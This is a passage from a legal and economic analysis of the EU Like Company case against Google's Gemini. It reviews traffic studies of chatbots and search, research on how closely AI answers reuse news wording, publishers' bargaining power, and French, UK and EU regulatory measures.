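*Like Company* is about a chatbot, and the most detailed evidence on chatbots concerns ChatGPT. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) analysed American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, including 409,133 ChatGPT sessions and about 62 million Google queries. People went on to at least one other website from 5.4% of the ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of the Google queries. Almost three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it in the ten months.

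Much of this gap may have nothing to do with answers replacing articles. People also ask ChatGPT to correct a letter or write code, tasks that wouldn't lead them to open an article. Shi and colleagues couldn't see the prompts, and some sessions involved no web search. The gap hardly changed when they compared the two services within the same household and week, or when they separately accounted for the kinds of website people were visiting around the same time, but these checks are rough substitutes for knowing what people asked.

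The visits that ChatGPT did produce were also less likely to help a company like the Hungarian publisher. The share of referrals going to advertising-funded sites was 27.5 percentage points lower for ChatGPT than for Google. Reference sites, academic publishers and software tools did better. This is partly because ChatGPT sessions were less likely than Google searches to happen while people were reading news.

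Publishers can also lose visits to chatbots that don't use their articles at all, because people who ask a chatbot may stop using a search engine. Households that started using ChatGPT at first made more searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo, but after 20 to 30 weeks they were making fewer, by about 39% of their earlier average. The households chose when to start, perhaps because of a new job or project that would have changed their searching anyway, so this comparison doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused either change.

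Shi and colleagues therefore studied a change that OpenAI made on 5 February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households that gained access used ChatGPT more, but their overall use of search engines did not detectably change. Those that had searched relatively little made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of about 36%. The comparison group was people who had used Gemini, so the result does not measure Gemini's own effect on visits.

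These data come from an early stage. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. An older comparison also suggests that chatbots send few visitors. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported in 2025 that, according to TollBit, AI search bots drove 95.7% less click-through traffic than ordinary Google searches. TollBit is a less neutral source because it runs a marketplace where publishers can charge AI companies, so it benefits if publishers believe that unpaid access is a bad deal.

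The third group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment was redirected to AI Mode, which is closer to the product in dispute because it runs on Gemini. They clicked through to publishers much less than people using ordinary Google. But many dropped out, and others installed software to get around the redirection. Those who stayed were probably unusually fond of chatbots, and Agarwal and Sen sensibly treat the result as exploratory.

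*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a trial of grounded answers about news that *The Washington Post* ran in October and November 2024. The trial covered 37,561 people who used the search box on the newspaper's site. For 10,922 of them, the newspaper placed an AI answer citing up to five of its articles above the normal results, while the rest saw only the results. The proportion who got the AI answer varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before they searched, but adjusting for these differences changed the estimates little.

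The trial is good evidence of how an answer affects which *Post* articles people choose. It can't show what a publisher loses to another company's chatbot, because everyone in the trial was already on the *Post*'s site, where the newspaper could still show them advertisements or sell them a subscription.

### How much wording do the answers reuse?

None of these traffic studies reports how closely AI answers follow their sources. Chapekis and colleagues collected the text of each Overview and recorded up to three of its cited sources, but they used this material to study clicks. A comparison would also require the full text of the sources, ideally as it stood when the system fetched it.

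In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang compared answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat with the pages they cited, checking whether the pages supported each statement. They found that the systems often copied or closely paraphrased those pages, and that answers with better support tended to seem less fluent and less useful. Staying close to the source's wording is an easy way to avoid mistakes, so making a chatbot more accurate could also make it copy more.

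The results are too old and too general to describe Gemini's answers about the news. The systems have changed greatly since 2023, and most of the questions were not about current events. Comparing answers sentence by sentence can also miss an article's order and emphasis, which affect whether its form of expression is recognisable.

Software can measure the longest run of words that an answer shares with an article. In the ferry story, the close paraphrase shares runs of up to ten words with individual sentences in the newspaper's article, including "because a footbridge would have cost nine times as much". The longest run in the version that reorders the facts is six words, "the first passenger in eleven years". Neither phrase is especially original. With a few more synonyms, the close paraphrase's longest run could fall below six words, and the paraphrase would still begin with the bell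 and end with the warm cake. The count is useful for finding copied passages, but a low count doesn't show that an answer is free of recognisable reuse.

Research on AI answers about news has focused on accuracy and attribution. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because it handled sources badly. The assessors had some reason to be strict, since they worked for organisations whose journalism the assistants were using, but an independent panel would probably still have found many errors.

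These scores are a poor measure of copying. An answer can be accurate whether it reproduces a whole article word for word or lists the article's facts in new words. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* examines "claim fidelity", or whether the summaries' claims match their sources. This measure has the same limitation. A study of accuracy would have caught the nonexistent dolphin pool in Gemini's answer but would not have measured how much of the article's expression the rest of the answer reused.

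An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found that 13% of the quotations AI assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. Quotation marks are therefore unreliable evidence of exact copying, and a publisher would have to check each quotation against the original.

A publisher looking for its articles in chatbot answers can't rely on the chatbot to name them. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. Across 1,600 queries, the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time.

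Research on what models memorise in training also can't show how much wording grounded answers reuse, because a model that has memorised no articles can still closely paraphrase one the system has just fetched.

### A study that would test both elements

Combining separate studies of clicks and wording would not show how often answers infringe. Suppose one study found that 20% of a chatbot's answers recognisably reused an article's expression, and another found that 40% left readers with no need to open the article. The share of answers that did both could be anywhere from zero to 20%. Researchers would have to measure both in the same answers.

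They could start with 200 recent articles, including short news items, investigations and commentary, and ask the chatbot the kinds of questions readers ask. The provider's records, if available, would confirm which pages the system had fetched. For each answer, an editor would write a second version with the same facts and length, but without the article's distinctive order or phrasing.

To test recognisability, the researchers would show people an answer and four reports of the same event, and ask which report the answer came from. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Suppose people picked the right article for 70% of the chatbot's answers and 40% of the editor's versions. The 40% would show that people can sometimes identify the source from the facts alone, perhaps because only one newspaper had mentioned the cake. The 30-percentage-point difference would be evidence that the chatbot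 had also kept recognisable expression.

A second group of people interested in the subject would each receive one of three texts at random, all with the same link to the article.

| What people receive | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| One neutral sentence saying what the article is about | How many people open the article when they have no answer to read |
| The editor's version, with the same facts in new words | How many visits the free facts replace |
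| The chatbot's own answer | Whether the reused expression replaces any further visits |

The researchers would record who opened the article and ask everyone what they still wanted to know. They would then show the article to those who hadn't opened it and ask whether it contained anything they had needed. This would distinguish people the answer had satisfied from people who had lost interest, and reveal when someone had trusted a wrong answer.

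The experiment would need to be fairly large. If 15% of people opened the article after reading the editor's version and 12% after reading the chatbot's answer, the researchers would need about 2,000 people in each of those groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice they would need more, because people who read about the same article tend to behave alike.

If as many readers skipped the article after reading the editor's version as after reading the chatbot's answer, the facts would be enough to explain the lost visits. Google could then argue that the reused expression had not replaced the article. That argument's success would depend on whether the law requires the reused expression by itself to be enough to replace the article, which an experiment cannot settle.

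## Whether publishers can refuse or charge

A newspaper that loses readers to lawful, factual answers could still recover some of the lost revenue by charging chatbot companies for access to its reporting. Szpunar writes at point 235 of the opinion, in a passage that Schrepel quotes, that his interpretation leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position" towards chatbot providers. Publishers could block scraping by technical means and sue over recognisable answers, and chatbots need press publications to answer questions about the news accurately.

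Schrepel says the opinion's balance depends on this premise. If publishers can sell access, leaving the facts free to use costs them much less than they fear, but if they can't, they bear most of the cost of free summaries.

### What publishers have to sell

Szpunar's reasoning is partly persuasive. A chatbot needs fresh articles to report yesterday's election result, so a newspaper with an effective paywall can make a provider choose between paying and relying on someone else's reporting. Szpunar's rule on unlawful access protects the newspaper if the provider bypasses the paywall.

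In a negotiation, a newspaper's right to sue over answers is probably worth less than access to its articles, provided it can withhold that access. A provider can avoid such claims by making its answers less like the articles, and it won't pay more for a licence than this would cost. If a provider could remove a newspaper's recognisable expression from its answers for €5,000 a year, the newspaper could hardly expect €50,000 for a licence that covered only that expression.

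AI companies pay some publishers. In December 2023 OpenAI made a deal with Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild* and *Politico*, that lets ChatGPT summarise its articles, including some behind paywalls. In January 2025 Google agreed to take a feed of current news from the Associated Press for Gemini. In May 2025 *The New York Times* licensed its work to Amazon, partly for summaries and short excerpts in products such as the voice assistant Alexa. *The Wall Street Journal* put the value of that deal at $20 million to $25 million a year, which is about 1% of the *Times*'s revenue.

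Lawsuits can also lead to deals. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial agreement.

These deals show that companies will pay for news, but they are weak evidence that publishers in general have a strong bargaining position. The sellers are mostly famous newspapers, large groups and news agencies. Many deals also cover training, archives or the settlement of a lawsuit, so the total doesn't show how much a company paid to use news in grounded answers. A local site funded by advertising, like balatonkornyeke.hu, has no paywalled archive to offer and little money for litigation.

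Pachal (2026) writes in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the big agreements with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and others seem to be slowing down, while some buyers are starting to pay when a publisher's content appears in an answer. Payment per use could suit small publishers better than large one-off deals because it doesn't require a famous name, but a site whose articles appear in few answers would earn very little.

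Some publishers are trying to charge AI companies without an agreement. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that they are adding terms to their websites that permit crawling only for search, and that they plan to bill AI companies that scrape for other purposes. The plan depends on courts accepting that a crawler's owner agrees to those terms by fetching a page, and it is far from certain that courts will.

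### Schrepel's objection

Economists judge each side's bargaining strength by its outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if negotiations fail. Schrepel objects that Szpunar asserts the publishers' strength without examining either side's outside option. That assertion is the most important of the 34 claims about the market that Schrepel counted in the opinion.

Schrepel finds the missing information eight points earlier, where Szpunar rejects implied consent because blocking Google's shared bots may affect a site's place in search results. He argues that this also undermines point 235, because a publisher that blocks the bots risks losing the search engine that brings it most of its readers. Google can ground its answers in another publisher's articles, so Schrepel concludes that Google can wait but the publisher cannot.

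The objection is persuasive for news that several outlets report. If one newspaper withdrew its story about a ferry reopening, a chatbot could use any of the others. The objection is weaker for an investigation that only one newspaper has published, but that exclusivity may last only a few hours. Once a rival has reported the main findings, a chatbot can take them from the rival, because anyone is free to use facts.

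Schrepel adds that the French, German, Spanish and British competition authorities and the European Commission have all examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020. Szpunar cites none of them. This is surprising because he makes a prediction about bargaining, although an Advocate General interpreting Article 15 has no duty to investigate the market.

Szpunar also described publishers' position differently in July 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, his opinion on the Italian payment rules referred to a "market characterised by a strong imbalance between platforms and publishers". The two opinions may still be consistent. The earlier case concerned Meta, whose social networks can operate without news. In 2023 Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay for it under a new law. A chatbot that refused to discuss current events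 would disappoint far more of its users.

The distinction works much better for companies that don't run a dominant search engine than for Google, the defendant in this case. OpenAI, for example, has its own crawlers, so a newspaper can block them without losing its place in Google's results.

### A newspaper's choice in numbers

An example shows how much the outside option matters. Suppose a newspaper would get a million visits a month if Google showed no AI answers, half of them from Google Search. At €10 per thousand visits, it would earn €10,000 a month.

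Google then introduces AI answers. If the newspaper allows Google to use its articles in them, its search visits fall from 500,000 to 400,000, with 360,000 coming from ordinary search results and 40,000 from links in the AI answers. The newspaper then earns €9,000 a month.

If the newspaper blocks Google's crawler completely, it loses all its search visits, while Google continues to show AI answers based on other newspapers. The newspaper then earns €5,000 a month, €4,000 less than if it allowed the crawler. It would therefore do better to allow the crawler even if Google paid nothing for its articles.

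Now suppose Google lets the newspaper withdraw from AI answers but keep its ordinary search listing. For stories that nobody else has covered, Google can no longer write an answer, so the newspaper regains all the search visits it had before AI answers. For stories that rival newspapers also covered, Google answers from their articles, and this newspaper loses the visits it used to get from links in those answers. Whether it gains visits overall depends on how many of its search visits are for exclusive stories.

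| The newspaper's choice | Search visits | Other visits | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in AI answers | 400,000 | 500,000 | €9,000 |
| Block the search crawler | 0 | 500,000 | €5,000 |
| Leave AI answers only, with 25% exclusive | 395,000 | 500,000 | €8,950 |
| Leave AI answers only, with 80% exclusive | 472,000 | 500,000 | €9,720 |
| Leave AI answers only, and all its rivals leave too | 500,000 | 500,000 | €10,000 |

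If 25% of its stories are exclusive, the newspaper can now refuse without a severe loss, but it gains nothing by refusing. Refusing breaks even at about 29%. At 80%, the newspaper earns €720 a month more by staying out of the AI answers than by appearing in them, so it can credibly demand at least that much to stay. The separate control therefore gives bargaining power mainly to publishers whose reporting is hard to replace.

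The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the specialist newspaper's exclusive stories stay exclusive, which favours the newspaper. It also leaves out the time and legal fees of negotiating. Szpunar accepts at point 137 that individual licensing would involve considerable transaction costs, and a lawyer could easily cost this newspaper more than a year of €720 payments.

Publishers would do best if they all withdrew together, because Google would then have no substitute. However, an agreement among competitors to boycott a customer can break competition law, and each publisher would be tempted to stay in to keep receiving links from Google. Collective licensing is a safer way to reduce the problem. Danish publishers have formed a joint body to negotiate with technology companies.

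Axel Springer tried a milder form of refusal in 2014, under Germany's earlier law on publishers' rights. For two weeks, Google showed only headlines from four of the publisher's websites, without text excerpts or pictures. Axel Springer reported that visits from Google's search results fell by 40% and visits from Google News by almost 80%. It then gave Google a free licence because it couldn't afford to lose that traffic, even though it was one of Europe's largest publishers and had an exclusive right.

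### What Google lets publishers block

Google's controls have improved since the period in Like Company's claim. The Irish Examiner reported in *Google's AI search gives websites dire choice* that when AI Overviews first appeared, publishers could keep their text out of them only by using settings that would probably also remove excerpts from their ordinary search listings. For a site that depends on search, this was close to Axel Springer's experiment.

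Google introduced a separate control for the Gemini chatbot in September 2023, called Google-Extended, which publishers add to robots.txt. According to Google's documentation, it now determines whether a site's content can be used to train future Gemini models and for grounding in the Gemini app, and does not affect the site's place in Google Search. It doesn't remove the site from AI Overviews or AI Mode, which Google treats as part of search.

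This complicates Schrepel's argument from shared bots. A publisher that uses Google-Extended still lets the crawler in but tells Google not to use the collected content for Gemini. If Google honours that instruction, the publisher can withhold its articles from Gemini, the product at issue in *Like Company*, without leaving search. But Google introduced the control more than three months after the period in Like Company's claim began, so publishers could not use it to keep their articles out of Bard in the summer of 2023.

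In June 2026 Google added a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that publishers anywhere in the world can use it without affecting their ordinary search rankings. But publishers with few exclusive stories, like the newspaper with 25% in the example, may still find that opting out isn't worthwhile.

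The controls also can't undo past training. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google told the British regulator it could not feasibly remove content added to its models before a publisher opted out. This matters less for answers about current news, which depend on grounding.

### The French cases

France was the first country to implement the press publishers' right, in 2019. Google responded that it would stop showing excerpts of French publishers' articles unless they let it do so for free. The right allowed publishers to refuse, but most agreed because they feared losing visibility to competitors that gave permission.

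In April 2020 the French competition authority found that this was likely to be an abuse of Google's dominant position and ordered it to negotiate in good faith. It fined Google €500 million in July 2021 for disobeying that order, and in June 2022 it made Google's promises about future negotiations binding. These decisions concern the same right as *Like Company*. They are strong evidence that an exclusive right does not necessarily give publishers bargaining power, because Google began to negotiate meaningfully with publishers only after the authority intervened.

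In March 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking its binding promises. One reason was Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. Google had used publishers' content to train Bard's underlying model without telling the publishers or the authority. Until it introduced Google-Extended, it had also given publishers no way to refuse this use without affecting how their content appeared in other Google services. The decision concerned training and the promises, so it does not establish that Gemini's answers infringe Article 15, but it does show that the link between search and AI was a practical problem during part of the period covered by Like Company's claim.

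The arrival of AI Overviews in France in July 2026 started another dispute. In August a trade association asked the competition authority to make Google negotiate payment for the summaries, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*. The association, whose complaint had the support of nearly 300 titles, wanted an order like one the authority had made against Meta in July, which required a payment plan and new talks with publishers. Google then announced that it had changed how it pays the French press, according to Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026).

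According to Boero (2026) in *Droits voisins*, the French parliament has since gone further with a law, adopted on 19 November 2026, that lets the media regulator Arcom demand data from online services, penalise them and set the payment.

### Britain and the European Commission

On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep content collected by its search crawler out of its generative AI. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the order covers training, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and grounding. It applies to AI features in search and to separate services such as Gemini. Google may not penalise publishers in its ordinary search results for opting out.

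The CMA also requires Google to credit publishers clearly and to give them detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI search features. These figures would help a publisher estimate what it could charge. Publishers will be able to withdraw individual pages from grounding in search, which would let a newspaper keep its exclusive investigations out of AI answers and leave its routine news in. Google told the CMA that it needed the nine-month implementation period to provide this page-level control.

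Several publishers wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because they might feel forced to stay in the more prominent feature. The CMA was not convinced that publishers needed finer controls than it had proposed. It also considered making Google use different crawlers for search and AI, but chose to allow a shared crawler and require controls for publishers. A publisher could block a separate AI crawler itself, but with a shared one it has to trust Google to follow its instructions, so the CMA's monitoring matters a great deal.

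One stated aim of the British order is to improve publishers' bargaining position, presumably because that position was not already strong. But the order is also evidence that regulation can make Szpunar's prediction more accurate. The CMA has not ordered Google to pay, though it says it may bring forward further measures to secure a fair exchange of value.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google has abused a dominant position by using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or giving them a way to refuse that doesn't risk their access to search. Foxglove's *Google's interference with freedom of speech and consumer access to news* (2025), a complaint by campaigners and independent publishers dated 30 June 2025, had already requested interim measures to stop Google using web content in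 AI Overviews without an opt-out.

The Commission is investigating AI answers in search, while Like Company's claim is about the chatbot, so Schrepel is slightly too broad in describing the investigation as concerning the same conduct as the opinion. The issue of bargaining power is still largely the same, because both products draw on material from Google's search crawler.

In July 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out and what would persuade them to do so. It also asked about Google's decision to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode. Five French publishing and digital marketing groups added a complaint on 29 October (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). They argue that publishers depend on Google to reach readers but have no effective control over AI features likely to replace visits to their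 sites. Their public statement contains no traffic figures. The investigation was still open at the end of October and could lead to binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, points out that authorities are requiring opt-outs before courts have decided whether grounding infringes copyright. Competition law can justify this, because a dominant company can impose unfair terms even for a use that copyright law doesn't restrict. But an authority that ordered payment for such a use would need a good explanation of what the payment was for.

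### Refusal and payment after *Meta*

The Court of Justice addressed payment on 12 May 2026 in *Meta* (C-797/23). Italian law requires online services to negotiate fair compensation with press publishers and to supply the data needed to calculate it. If the two sides can't agree, AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, can set the amount. Meta argued that these rules conflicted with Article 15 and with its freedom to conduct a business.

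The Court held that EU law allows such a system on certain conditions, which the Italian court must check. The payment must be in return for permission to copy a publication or make it available to the public. Publishers must remain free to refuse permission or grant it for free. A service that doesn't use the publications must not have to pay.

The Court said at paragraph 62 of the judgment that Member States may not replace the exclusive right with "a mere right to compensation". The exclusive right lets a publisher refuse, so a chatbot company needs an agreement before it uses the publisher's articles. If the publisher could only claim a fee, the company could start using them and negotiate the price later.

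A single Member State can't introduce a "permitted-but-paid" system for uses that fall within Article 15. But the Court was interpreting what Member States may do under the present Directive, which the EU legislators could amend. They already allow some exceptions with compensation, such as the one for private copying. Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, therefore goes too far in concluding that proposals to let AI companies train on protected material without consent, in return for payment, have no legal foundation.

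The Court's view of bargaining power also differs from Szpunar's at point 235. The Court found that publishers are in "a weaker negotiating position" on fair remuneration because only the services have the information needed to value the use, such as the revenue it generates. This finding concerns only publishers' knowledge of what the use is worth, not their ability to refuse a deal. But a publisher that doesn't know how many answers use its articles will find it hard to ask for the right amount, no matter how much the chatbot depends on them.

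The Court accepted two duties that could help publishers. A service must supply the relevant data, and it must not make a publisher's content less visible in search results during negotiations. The second duty would have protected French publishers from the pressure they faced in 2019. It also directly improves a publisher's alternative to a deal, because it stops a search company from making refusal more damaging during the talks. These duties apply only in countries that have adopted them, and only to services that use or intend to use press publications.

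Szpunar considers grounding an online use of a press publication, so a publisher could argue that chatbot providers must pay for every grounded answer. But the Court ties payment to permission, so when a grounded answer needs no permission under Szpunar's approach, a compulsory payment under Article 15 would have nothing to compensate.

Together, *Meta* and Szpunar's test give publishers a legal claim to payment for close paraphrases but probably not for ordinary factual summaries. If 2% of a chatbot's answers about a newspaper recognisably replaced its articles, a fee based on permission would cover only that 2%, and the provider could reduce that share by rewriting its answers. The same limit would apply if Arcom set payments for chatbots under France's new law. It could set a price for uses that need a licence, but the press publishers' right would not let it charge for news that anyone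 is free to repeat.

Publishers can still sell things that the law doesn't require providers to buy. A provider might pay for a reliable feed, a paywalled archive or articles an hour before its competitors get them. The judgment doesn't prevent such contracts, and *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reports that Google is exploring new kinds of AI partnership. However, those payments will depend on whether publishers can withhold something valuable, so most small, free news sites still face the choice in the example.
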